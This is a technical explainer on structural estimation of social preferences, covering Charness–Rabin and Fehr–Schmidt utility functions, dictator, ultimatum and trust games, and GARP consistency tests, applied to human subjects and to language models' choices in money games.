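# Estimating how much weight language models give to themselves, others and rules from their choices in games

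## What is being estimated, and from what kind of choices?

Structural estimation is a method from economics for summarising many choices in a few numbers. The researcher models the choices with a utility function and a rule for how randomness enters them, then finds the parameter values that best reproduce the observed choices. When a language model plays simple games about money, these values describe how much its choices favour its own payoff, how much they favour the other player's, and how much they depend on a rule such as "do not lie".

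A payoff is the amount a player receives at the end of a game. A utility function assigns a number to each option, and a chooser tends to take the option with the highest number. In the simplest case, that number is the sum of the players' payoffs, each multiplied by a weight. A selfish chooser gives the other player's payoff a weight of zero, while a utilitarian chooser weights both payoffs equally and so cares only about their total. A rule weight is the utility an option gains by complying with a rule, whatever the payoffs.

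### Three motives, one choice

A menu is the set of options in one decision. Suppose that on one menu, Left pays the chooser 600 and a stranger 600, while Right pays the chooser 500 and the stranger 300. A selfish chooser takes Left because 600 is more than 500. A utilitarian takes Left because its total is 1,200 rather than 800. Someone who follows the rule "split equally whenever you can" takes Left because it is the equal split. Since all three make the same choice, repeating this menu would not reveal which of them is choosing.

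A different menu separates the selfish chooser from the other two. If Left pays the chooser 700 and the stranger 200, and Right pays them 600 each, the selfish chooser picks Left, while the utilitarian and the equal splitter pick Right. A two-option menu can sort choosers into only two groups, so telling the utilitarian from the equal splitter takes another menu. If Left pays them 400 each, and Right pays the chooser 375 and the stranger 750, only the utilitarian picks Right. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, the economists Charness and Rabin (2002) gave both menus to people in Berkeley and Barcelona, who knew that some of their decisions would be paid out in cash.

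| Left (chooser / other) | Right (chooser / other) | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equal splitter | People choosing Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 600 | 500 / 300 | Left | Left | Left | (invented example) |
| 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | Left | Right | Right | 73% of 22 |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | Left | Right | Left | 48% of 48 |

Each chooser now makes a distinct set of choices across the menus, but someone who follows no rule and dislikes unequal outcomes would make the same three choices as the equal splitter. One way to isolate a rule is to hold the payoffs fixed and change only whether the rule applies. The economist Uri Gneezy did this in 2005 with a game in which one player, who alone knows the payoffs, tells a second player which of two options is better for the second player. As Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) recount in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, many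 senders told the truth even though lying would have earned them more, and people chose differently between the same sums of money when no lie was involved. A utility function that contains only payoffs cannot produce that difference.

### The games, and what a cooperation rate leaves out

The menus above are small versions of the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say. The dictator's expectations about the recipient's behaviour therefore do not affect the choice. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Actual gifts cluster at zero and at half the sum. Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 3,500 dictators, all of whom had correctly identified the choice that paid them most. On average, these dictators gave away 30.8 percent of the sum.

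In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. Proposers in developed economies typically offer 40 to 50 percent. This could reflect generosity or self-interest, because responders reject low offers often enough to make an offer of about that size the most profitable one. *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey by Cooper and Kagel (2013), describes how Robert Forsythe and colleagues separated the two explanations in 1994 by removing the responder's ability to reject. The most common offer dropped from an even split to zero, although a cluster of proposers still offered an even split. Fear of rejection therefore accounted for much of the apparent generosity, but some concern for the other player remained.

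In the trust game, a first player can send money to a second. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, often by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. Charness and Rabin point out that the amounts returned are typically consistent with the sharing in dictator games, where the chooser has received no favour. Returning money may therefore not be a sign of gratitude, even though it looks like one.

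Two further games concern cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. The public goods game extends this problem to a group. Suppose four players can each contribute to a pool, and each unit contributed pays 0.4 to every player. A player who contributes one unit loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

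*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives reasons not to treat the share of cooperative moves in such games as a measure of concern for others. Cooperation may come from concern for the other player, from an expectation that it will be repaid, or from a mistaken prediction of what the opponent will do. Apparent selfishness may come from a failure to plan ahead.

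The same weights can produce a cooperation rate of 100 percent or zero, depending on what the chooser expects its partner to do. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A chooser puts a weight of 0.7 on its own payoff and 0.3 on its partner's. If it expects the partner to defect, cooperating is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. If it expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so it defects.

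Rejections in the ultimatum game are similarly ambiguous, because turning down a low offer both reduces inequality and punishes the proposer. Charness and Rabin removed the proposer's decision and had 36 people choose between 200 for themselves with 800 for the other person, and nothing for either. All 36 chose the first option. This is evidence against a strong preference for equality, but it is weaker than it seems, because only 9 percent of responders chose nothing for both even when the other player had first passed up an even split of 500 each.

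### What a fitted weight adds

The weights set an exchange rate between one's own payoff and the other person's. A chooser with a weight of 0.9 on its own payoff and 0.1 on the other person's will give up one unit only if the other gains more than nine. It will therefore give up 25 so that the other gains 350, a ratio of 14 (the last row of the table), but it will not give up 100 so that the other gains 400, a ratio of 4 (the row above). The same weights can be used to predict choices from menus that nobody has tried yet. For example, this chooser should refuse to lose 50 so that the other gains 300, and the researcher can check whether it does.

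Checks of this kind show what a single weight leaves out. In the menu with 700 and 200, helping costs 100, gives the other person 400 and leaves both with the same amount, and 73 percent of people helped. Charness and Rabin ran another menu with the same cost and benefit, but helping left the helper behind, with 500 against 700, and only 33 percent of 36 people helped. One menu was run in Berkeley and the other in Barcelona, so part of the gap could be due to differences between the participants. But the gap is large, and it is one reason to let the weight on the other person depend on who is ahead.

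Weights also describe people who fit no pure type. James Andreoni and John Miller varied the price of giving in a series of dictator games. According to Capraro and colleagues, about 23 percent of the subjects in those games were perfectly selfish, 14 percent always equalised payoffs and 6 percent behaved as strict utilitarians. The other 57 percent fell between these types, and describing their choices required a function with fitted parameters.

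A fitted weight applies only to a limited range of situations. Charness and Rabin warn that their fitted values depend on the games they chose to study. A utility function written for two players does not cover three until someone extends it. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, add that it also cannot account for new facts, such as half of the participants being friends, without new assumptions and re-estimation.

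### How a language model makes a choice

A language model receives a text, the prompt, which here describes the menu and asks for an answer such as A or B. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and τ is the sampling temperature, then

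P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose A scores one point more than B and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then answers A about 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of A answers approaches 100 percent. A researcher who samples at zero therefore learns which option scores higher but not by how much, however many times they repeat the question.

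There are two ways to obtain the probabilities, and Buchanan and Foster (2026) use both in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. For models whose internal parameters are public, they read the scores of the answer tokens directly. For closed models, they ask the same question many times and estimate the probabilities from the answers, as they would with people. They restrict the answer to a single token and compare the result to fast, associative judgement in humans. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the scores at the final answer depend on that reasoning, so a researcher has to sample the whole response repeatedly to learn how often the model chooses each option.

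Researchers can easily repeat a trial because the model carries nothing over from one trial to the next unless they put it into the prompt. Horton and colleagues had each simulated player face each allocation menu 100 times at a temperature of 1. With 100 independent answers, an observed share of 70 percent has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. More samples shrink that margin, but they still describe only the response to that wording and can't be treated as answers from different people.

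Human subjects, by contrast, remember earlier rounds and may guess what the experiment is about. They also tire, which keeps sessions short. The 467 participants in Charness and Rabin's experiments made only two to eight choices each, so Charness and Rabin estimated average weights for the whole group and judged it difficult to estimate them for each individual. But human subjects play for real money, and average earnings were about $9 in Barcelona and $16 in Berkeley. When students in Barcelona answered survey questions about hypothetical games, some of their answers pointed to a stronger dislike of inequality than choices in the paid games did. In the usual experiment on a language model, every game is hypothetical in this sense, because no one pays the model the "payoff" stated in the prompt.

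### Utility as a description

A fitted utility function describes a language model's choices as if the model were maximising that function, with some noise. This doesn't assume that the model calculates utilities. Economists have long defended the same reading for people. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he solves the equations of mechanics before each one, even though he doesn't, and that a theory should be judged by its predictions.

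Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token with the softmax is mathematically the same as adding random noise of a certain shape to each score and taking the highest total, which is the standard economic model of noisy choice. The scores take the place of utility in that model, and they can be read directly from a language model, whereas in a human experiment the economist has to infer the utility. But the equivalence holds for any scores, including scores that reflect a bias towards the letter A, so whether they track payoffs in a stable way has to be tested. In Buchanan and Foster's investment menus, moving an option to a different position could change the value that a model's scores implied for it.

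### From bargaining experiments to language models

The method grew out of puzzles in bargaining. In 1989 Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth reported that 81 percent of the counter-offers players made after rejecting an offer would have left them with less money than the offer they rejected, and discussed how a utility function would have to change to allow for this. According to Cooper and Kagel, Gary Bolton wrote down an explicit function for bargaining games in 1991, and around 2000 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, and Bolton with Axel Ockenfels, proposed functions meant to cover many games. Charness and Rabin then designed menus for which the rival theories made different predictions, and estimated the weights together with a precision parameter, which measures how closely choices follow utility. In 2023 the first draft of the paper by Horton and colleagues used these menus with versions of GPT-3.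 It compared the models' choices with people's but did not fit weights to the models. Other researchers soon tested whether models' choices were consistent enough to support a utility function. By 2026, according to the overview in Abels and colleagues, several groups were estimating parameters for inequality aversion, risk and patience directly from language models' choices.

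## Which utility functions describe concern for oneself and for others?

Two weights on the other person's payoff are enough to describe most of the motives that appear in two-player games. The weight ρ applies when the chooser has more than the other person, and σ applies when the chooser has less. Charness and Rabin built their utility function around these weights, so that rival theories became different values of the same parameters. If x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other person's, then

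U = (1 − w)x + wy, where w = ρr + σs + θq.

The letters r, s and q are switches. The first, r, equals 1 when the chooser is ahead, and s equals 1 when the chooser is behind. The third, q, equals −1 when the other person has misbehaved. Otherwise each switch is 0. Without misbehaviour, the function reduces to two cases:

- ahead (x > y): U = (1 − ρ)x + ρy
- behind (x < y): U = (1 − σ)x + σy

At equal payoffs U is simply x, so utility does not jump when the chooser passes from one case to the other.

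Each weight determines how much a chooser will give up to change the other person's payoff. Suppose a chooser who is ahead gives up c units so that the other person gains one. The chooser loses (1 − ρ)c in utility and gains ρ, so the sacrifice is worthwhile if c is below ρ/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.25, the chooser will give up as much as a third of a unit. When the chooser is behind, σ replaces ρ in the formula. If σ is negative, the chooser will give up as much as −σ/(1 − σ) units to take one unit away from the other person.

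### Which values stand for which motive

| Motive | ρ (ahead) | σ (behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weighting of payoffs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Concern only for the worst off | 1 | 0 |
| Inequality aversion | between 0 and 1 | negative |
| Competitiveness | negative | negative, and below ρ |

A utilitarian chooser weights both payoffs equally. With ρ = 1 and σ = 0, utility equals the smaller of the two payoffs, which is the other person's when the chooser is ahead and the chooser's own when behind. An inequality-averse chooser gives to those who have less and would like to take from those who have more. A competitive chooser wants the other person to have less, whether the chooser is ahead or behind.

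Many people fall between equal weighting and pure concern for the worst off. In an appendix, Charness and Rabin describe a chooser who puts a share k of the weight on the social good and the rest on their own payoff. The social good is itself a mixture, with a share m on the lowest payoff and 1 − m on the total. For two players, this works out as

ρ = k / (1 + k(1 − m)) and σ = (1 − m)ρ.

The ratio of σ to ρ therefore shows how much of the concern for others is concern for whoever has least. If the two weights are equal, m is 0 and only the total counts. If σ is zero and ρ is positive, m is 1 and all of the concern is for the worse-off person.

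### The same function in other notations

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's function of 1999 starts from the chooser's own payoff and subtracts a penalty for inequality. The penalty is α for each unit by which the chooser is behind (envy) and β for each unit by which the chooser is ahead (guilt). Collecting the terms for x and y gives:

- ahead: U = x − β(x − y) = (1 − β)x + βy
- behind: U = x − α(y − x) = (1 + α)x − αy

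Comparing these with the two cases above gives ρ = β and σ = −α. For two players, then, the Fehr–Schmidt function is the Charness–Rabin function without the reciprocity term, restricted to choosers who dislike inequality in both directions. Fehr and Schmidt discuss the case in which being behind hurts more than being ahead, so α is larger than β.

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) uses the same two-part linear form but writes β for ρ and α for σ. Its α has the opposite sign to Fehr and Schmidt's, so an envious person has a negative α in this model and a positive α in theirs.

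Abels and colleagues, who fit their function to language models, split the weights another way. Apart from a term for environmental outcomes, their utility is proportional to

(1 − a)x + ay − e|x − y|,

where a is the share of concern that goes to the other person's payoff and e is the dislike of a gap in either direction. When the chooser is ahead, the gap is x − y and the weight on the other person comes to a + e. When the chooser is behind, it comes to a − e. So ρ = a + e and σ = a − e, and in reverse a is the average of ρ and σ, while e is half the difference between them.

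Under this conversion, ρ and σ cannot have a negative sum, because Abels and colleagues keep a between 0 and 1. But in Fehr and Schmidt's main case the sum is β − α, which is negative. The function therefore cannot represent a chooser who minds being behind more than being ahead, or a competitive one. If a language model had such preferences, fitting the function would push a towards zero and misstate the other weights.

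### Three menus and four choosers

The table below applies the weights to three of the menus that Charness and Rabin gave to people. Each cell lists the utility of Left, the utility of Right and the choice, in that order. The inequality-averse chooser has a guilt weight of 0.4 and an envy weight of 0.5.

| Chooser | ρ | σ | 700/200 or 600/600 | 600/300 or 500/700 | 200/800 or 0/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
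| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 700, 600: Left | 600, 500: Left | 200, 0: Left |
| Equal weighting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 450, 600: Right | 450, 600: Right | 500, 0: Left |
| Inequality-averse | 0.4 | −0.5 | 500, 600: Right | 480, 400: Left | −100, 0: Right |
| Competitive | −0.2 | −0.5 | 800, 600: Left | 660, 400: Left | −100, 0: Right |

In the middle menu, for example, the inequality-averse chooser is ahead on the left, so utility is 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 300 = 480. On the right the chooser is behind, so utility is 1.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 700 = 400.

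Every chooser has a different pattern of answers. However, the menus would not separate equal weighting from concern for the worst off, because a chooser with either would pick Right, Right, Left. Separating them takes a menu such as a choice between 400/400 and 375/750, where the second option has a higher total but a lower minimum payoff.

The last menu also puts an upper bound on envy. Its left option's utility is 200 − 600α, which is negative only if α is above 1/3. All 36 people who faced this menu chose the left option, so envy that strong must have been rare among them.

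### When the other person has behaved badly

The term θq lowers the weight on the other person by θ after misbehaviour, whether the chooser is ahead or behind. Charness and Rabin added it because people chose differently from the same menu depending on what the other player had done earlier. When choosing between 400 each and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other player, 48 percent of people in Barcelona gave up 25 to help. When the other player had first turned down 550 each to force this choice, only 7 percent of 44 people gave up the 25. In Berkeley the share fell from 50 to 18 percent.

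In the model, a chooser gives up 25 here only if the weight on the other player's payoff is above 25/375, or about 0.07. A chooser with σ = 0.15 therefore helps. If θ is 0.11, misbehaviour by the other player lowers the weight to 0.04, and the same chooser refuses.

Kindness had no matching effect. When the other player had given up 725 or more to offer the choice, 38 or 39 percent helped, fewer than when the other player had done nothing. The Charness–Rabin function therefore has no term that rewards kindness. Bruhin and colleagues include one term that applies after a kind act and another that applies after an unkind one.

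The researcher has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Charness and Rabin counted a move as misbehaviour if it violated concern for total and lowest payoffs, and found similar results when they used inequality aversion as the standard instead. They could not tell from their data which definition people use.

### What people's weights look like

Charness and Rabin estimated their group's average weights from 903 choices in two-player games. Without the reciprocity term, ρ was 0.42 and σ was −0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero. In terms of the appendix model, the average chooser put 58 percent of the weight on their own payoff and 42 percent on the lower of the two payoffs. A single weight for both positions came out at 0.21 and fitted much worse. With reciprocity included, misbehaviour lowered the weight by 0.11. (Their results table prints this as −0.111, with the sign reversed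 from their formula.)

The average σ can be near zero even when people care about the payoffs of those ahead of them, because some choose to raise those payoffs and others choose to keep them down. About half of the choosers paid 25 to put someone else further ahead. On another menu, 31 percent of 26 people kept the other person at 400 when they could have raised that person to 750 for free.

Bruhin and colleagues looked for such groups. They had students in Zurich make 117 choices between two options, then repeated the exercise three months later. The analysis covers 160 people and 18,720 choices per session. They used a finite mixture model, which sorts people into a few types and estimates each type's weights at the same time, without the researcher specifying in advance what the types are like.

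| Group | ρ (ahead) | σ (behind) | Change after kindness | Change after unkindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Rabin, everyone | 0.42 | 0.02 | not in the model | −0.11 |
| Bruhin and colleagues, everyone | 0.26 | 0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
| Strongly altruistic (40%) | 0.46 | 0.16 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Moderately altruistic (47%) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Averse to being behind (12%) | −0.15* | −0.44 | +0.17* | −0.08* |

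*Not distinguishable from zero. The Zurich figures come from the first session.

The price formula implies that a strongly altruistic person who is ahead will pay 86 cents to give someone else a dollar, and a moderately altruistic one will pay 15 cents. A person who is averse to being behind will pay about 30 cents to reduce the payoff of someone who is ahead by a dollar. (Bruhin and colleagues print 78 cents, but their own function gives 0.437/1.437, or 0.30.) Three months later, 76 percent of the participants were classified as the same type.

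Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type. Several earlier studies had classed about half of their subjects as selfish, but Bruhin and colleagues suggest that many of these people were moderately altruistic. If an experiment offers few chances to help others by giving up only a little money, it can't distinguish a weight of 0.13 on others' payoffs from a weight of zero. A language model could be misclassified as selfish in the same way.

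The two averages for ρ, 0.42 and 0.26, correspond to prices of about 73 and 35 cents, a wide range for a human benchmark. The menus may partly explain the difference, since several of Charness and Rabin's offered an equal split and none of the Zurich dictator menus did. Bruhin and colleagues cite a small ultimatum game in which 71 percent of proposers chose 10/10 over keeping 17 and offering 3. Only 33 percent chose 9/11 when it replaced the equal split.

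The results depend on the participants too. A study of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, also cited by Bruhin and colleagues, classed roughly two thirds as inequality-averse, a type that did not appear among the Zurich students.

For these reasons, a language model with a ρ of 0.3 is within the human range, but we can learn little from that number alone about which people the model resembles. The comparison is fairer when people and the model choose from the same menus.

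### What straight lines leave out

With a linear utility function, the amount of their own payoff that choosers will give up to raise the other's by one unit stays the same however much they have already given, until the two payoffs are equal. In the dictator game, where each unit given lowers the dictator's payoff by one unit, a dictator with ρ below 1/2 therefore keeps everything, and one with ρ above 1/2 gives until the split is equal. The model explains why gifts cluster at zero and at half, but it can account for gifts of 20 or 30 percent only as errors.

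A person whose concern fades as the other person's payoff rises would choose such gifts deliberately. Only a curved utility function can represent this, such as the constant-elasticity (CES) function that economists fit to choices from budgets. Bruhin and colleagues fitted one to their data and found no sign of curvature. But they had not designed their two-option menus to detect it, and the CES function cannot represent aversion to being behind.

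Under a linear function, the size of the stakes also doesn't affect which option is chosen. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand multiplies every utility by a thousand and leaves the ranking of options unchanged, so a chooser who gives up 25 so that someone else gets 350 should also give up 25,000 so that the other person gets 350,000.

When a choice affects three people, the utility function has to specify how the chooser compares the other two with each other. Charness and Rabin let 24 people choose either 575 for themselves and each of two others, or 600 for themselves, 900 for one of the others and 300 for the other. Just over half (54 percent) chose the equal payoffs. A function that depends only on one's own payoff and the others' average predicts that everyone takes the extra 25, because the chooser's payoff equals that average in both options. Both the many-player version of Fehr–Schmidt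 and concern for the worst off can explain why people chose the equal payoffs.

Intentions are harder to include. The reciprocity term adds or removes a fixed amount of concern, whereas people seem to judge how kind or unkind an act was. Bruhin and colleagues found this when they used their estimates to predict behaviour in new games. In one game, a player could take 900 and leave the subject 300 instead of choosing 600 each. The estimates implied that neither altruistic type would ever pay to punish this, yet both did. They also implied that people averse to being behind would never repay trust, but many did when it cost them little. Bruhin and colleagues explain that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in those used to make the estimates. They propose measuring how kind an act seems and adding that to the function.

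### The objection from language

Capraro and colleagues object to all utility functions that depend only on payoffs, including curved ones. Under such a function, two descriptions of the same payoffs must lead to the same choice, but they review experiments in which the description changed what people chose. In a game where one person decides between an equal division and a larger total, people were more likely to choose the equal division when it was called "more fair" and the larger total when it was called "more generous". Responders in the ultimatum game refused more offers when refusing was described as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was described as "reducing the proposer's payoff".

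Some of this evidence can be interpreted in other ways. People cooperated at different rates in a prisoner's dilemma depending on whether it was called the "community game" or the "Wall Street game", but the name may have changed what they expected their partner to do. Expectations about a partner can't explain the results for the choice between fairness and generosity, because one person decides alone. Some experiments found more generosity when the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it, but several later ones did not.

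People's choices also depend on options they don't choose. In a study by John List, dictators had $10 and recipients had $5, and about 70 percent of dictators gave something. When List added the option of taking $1 from the recipient, the cluster of gifts at $2.50 disappeared, although only 20 percent of dictators took the dollar. Some people who would have given now gave nothing, which is inconsistent with any fixed ranking of payoffs, because giving and not giving were both still available with the same payoffs.

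The objection does not rule out utility functions, and Capraro and colleagues say as much: the trouble lies in making utility depend on payoffs alone. A description can enter as a further term, so that

U = (utility of the payoffs) + (utility of the action as described).

An otherwise selfish chooser who values the word "fair" at 120 will pick 600/600 over 700/200 when the equal split is labeled "fair", and will pick 700/200 when it is not. Terms for following norms, or for acting as one would want everyone to act, have the same form.

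If the added term can take a different value for every phrase, the utility function can fit any set of choices but cannot predict choices for a new phrase. Capraro and colleagues hope that sentiment analysis, which automatically scores the tone of a text, could supply these values in advance.

A label could also change the weights instead of adding a separate bonus. Varying the payoffs can distinguish these two effects. A selfish chooser for whom the label is worth 120 will give up as much as 120, however little the other person gains. If the label instead raises ρ from 0 to 0.2, the chooser will give up at most a quarter of the other person's gain, and nothing when there is no gain. Abels and colleagues described each of their games in only one way, so their estimates for language models do not separate the effect of the payoffs on a weight from the effect of the wording.

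## Are a model's choices consistent enough to have a utility function?

An estimation program will return a weight for any set of choices, even random ones. Before trusting the weight, researchers therefore check whether any utility function could have produced the choices. When the choices are made from budgets, economists have an exact test that assumes almost nothing about the function's shape.

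### Dictator games with a price of giving

The price of giving is the amount a dictator loses for each unit the recipient gains. In the ordinary dictator game it is always 1, so the game does not show how a dictator would respond to other prices. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price by asking 176 economics students to divide tokens that could be worth different amounts to the student and to an anonymous recipient. In one task, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point to the student or two points to the recipient, so the price was 1/2. Most students faced eight budgets with prices from 1/3 to 3, and 34 faced three more budgets, which widened the range to between 1/4 and 4. With 40 tokens to divide, the students passed on 32 percent at a price of 1/3 and 20 percent at a price of 3.

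On a graph of the two payoffs, each budget is a straight line, and the price sets its slope. Lines with different slopes can cross, and a pair of payoffs near the crossing may be available under both budgets, so a later choice can contradict an earlier one.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, collected many more choices per person. Each of 76 Berkeley students clicked on a point on a graph 50 times, each time with a new, randomly drawn budget. Fifty choices were enough to analyse each student separately, whereas Andreoni and Miller had to pool students into groups for their estimates. Their 2007 article of the same title, by Fisman and colleagues, adds budgets for three people, which show how a chooser trades off the payoffs of two others.

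### GARP and Afriat's theorem

A bundle is a pair of payoffs, written as (own payoff, other's payoff). If a chooser takes bundle A when bundle B was affordable, economists call A "directly revealed preferred" to B. If A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is "revealed preferred" to C, and so on for chains of any length. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that if A is revealed preferred to B, then A must have cost at least the whole budget when the chooser took B.

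Suppose a chooser has an income of 12. At prices (1, 2), a unit for the other person costs twice as much as a unit for the chooser, and the chooser takes (2, 5). At prices (2, 1), a unit for the other person costs half as much as a unit for the chooser, and the chooser takes (5, 2). Each choice uses up the income, but the other bundle would have cost only 9 (5 + 4 on the first budget and 4 + 5 on the second). This violates GARP. No utility function that rises with both payoffs can fit these choices, because the first implies that (2, 5) is better than (5, 2) and the second implies the reverse.

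Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that nothing else needs checking. In its modern form, his theorem covers any finite list of choices from straight-line budgets, where the chooser takes bundle *x*ₜ at prices *p*ₜ. Three conditions are equivalent:

- The choices satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers *u*ₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each choice, such that *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for all choices *s* and *t*.
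- There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that each choice maximises on its budget.

In the second condition, *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle, λₜ (unrelated to the precision λ) is the value of an extra unit of income, and *p*ₜ·*x* is the cost of bundle *x*. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 3 less than the one chosen, so the inequalities become *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

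Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models with GARP, which requires no human labels or correct answers. The argument relies on Afriat's theorem, under which choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function. Once a model's choices pass, no further test of the same choices can show that they fail to maximise one. However, many functions may fit the choices, so passing does not determine the weights. Andrews also stresses that a model's objective can be coherent and still be terrible.

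### How large is a violation?

Almost everyone who makes enough choices violates GARP at least once (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026, *Ever since Ellsberg*), so researchers measure how far the choices are from satisfying it.

The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). A rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the chooser spent, and the CCEI is the largest *e* at which the violations disappear. In the example, the rejected bundles cost 9 when the chooser spent 12, so the CCEI is 0.75. Economists often take this to mean that the chooser wastes up to a quarter of the budget, although Andrews notes that this kind of reading is disputed.

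The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that together satisfy GARP. It equals 1/2 in the example, since either choice is consistent on its own. One large mistake among 50 choices can lower the CCEI a lot while the Houtman–Maks index stays at 0.98, whereas many tiny mistakes can lower the Houtman–Maks index a lot while the CCEI stays high. The Houtman–Maks index is slow to compute when violations overlap, and Fisman and colleagues could report only a lower bound for some students.

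The CCEI can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. This happens when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one, so an arbitrarily small change in a choice would remove the violation. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 18 students violated GARP, and 14 of them had a CCEI of 1. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range removes this problem if the chooser always spends the whole budget.

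### Could the budgets have caught a random chooser?

If no two budget lines cross, every chooser who spends the whole budget satisfies GARP. Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate choosers who pick a random point on each line and count how many violate GARP. With Andreoni and Miller's eight budgets, 78 percent of random choosers violated it, and with eleven budgets, 95 percent did. Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers with 50 budgets, and all of them violated it.

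A high CCEI is also weaker evidence of consistency when there are fewer budgets. Random choosers averaged 0.60 over 50 budgets, but 0.91 over eight. A widely used cutoff of 0.95 has no special justification. Fisman and colleagues adjust for this problem by rescaling each person's CCEI so that 0 is the random average and 1 means no violations. On that scale, a CCEI of 0.95 becomes about 0.88 with 50 budgets and only 0.44 with eight.

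People appear less consistent on harder tests. Only three of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students had a CCEI below 0.95. In the experiment with 50 budgets, 35 of 76 students scored below 0.95, and 68 violated GARP at least once. Still, 54 of the 76 had a CCEI above 0.90, compared with 12 of the 25,000 simulated random choosers.

Bronars's random choosers are not very realistic, because real people often keep everything or split equally. Andreoni and Miller ran a second simulation that drew each choice from the ones their students had made on the same budget. In this simulation, 76 percent of choosers were violators with eight budgets and 86 percent with eleven, so the test was somewhat weaker against realistic choices than Bronars's figures suggest.

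### What the CES function adds

If the choices come close to passing, the researcher can fit a specific function, usually the constant-elasticity (CES) function,

U = [(1 − w)xᶜ + wyᶜ]^(1/c),

where x and y are again the chooser's and the other person's payoffs, and w is the weight on the other person. The curvature c, which is at most 1, measures how the chooser trades equality against efficiency, meaning a larger total. (Papers usually print the weight on one's own payoff, 1 − w, and write ρ for c. That ρ has nothing to do with the Charness–Rabin weight.)

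At a price of giving p, the chooser's best bundle has the ratio

x/y = [p(1 − w)/w]^(1/(1 − c)).

The table below applies this to choosers with w = 1/2 on the two budgets from the GARP example.

| Curvature c | Choice at prices (1, 2) | Choice at prices (2, 1) | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | 12 |
| 0.5 | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | 10 |
| approaching 0 | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | 9 |
| −1 | (5.0, 3.5) | (3.5, 5.0) | 8.5 |
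| approaching −∞ | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 8 |

At c = 1, the function is the linear one, with the same weights whether the chooser is ahead or behind, and the chooser gives everything to whoever is cheaper to pay. As c falls, the chooser accepts a smaller total in exchange for a smaller gap between the two people's payoffs. Near c = 0, the chooser spends a fixed share of the budget on each person, whatever the prices.

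Researchers estimate w and c by comparing the share of the budget a person kept with the share the function predicts, plus an error term. Fisman and colleagues did this for the 45 students who had a CCEI of at least 0.80 and did not keep nearly everything. Twenty-two had a c between 0.1 and 0.9, so they leaned towards a larger total payoff, while 14 had moderately negative values and leaned towards equality. The other nine were close to c = 1, c = 0 or equal payoffs.

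Ordinary budgets cannot reveal envy, because someone who would pay to lower the other person's payoff keeps everything, as a selfish person does. Andreoni and Miller therefore gave 34 students a task in which they chose the value of tokens that were already divided. For example, a student with 10 tokens, paired with someone who had 130, could make every token worth anything from 0 to 10 cents. A selfish student would choose 10 cents. Eight of the 34 chose a lower value at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person, and so gave up money to reduce the other person's payoff by a larger amount.

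### GPT-3.5's budgets

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first such test on a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They had it divide 100 points between two goods on each of 25 budgets, and repeated the whole set 100 times at a sampling temperature of zero. In the social version, the goods were payments to the model and to a randomly matched person. Other versions tested choices about risk, payment dates, and food (meat and tomatoes).

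In the social version, 81 of the 100 runs had no GARP violations, and the average CCEI was 0.997. A representative sample of Americans averaged 0.967 on the same tasks. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9 percent of random choosers violated GARP.

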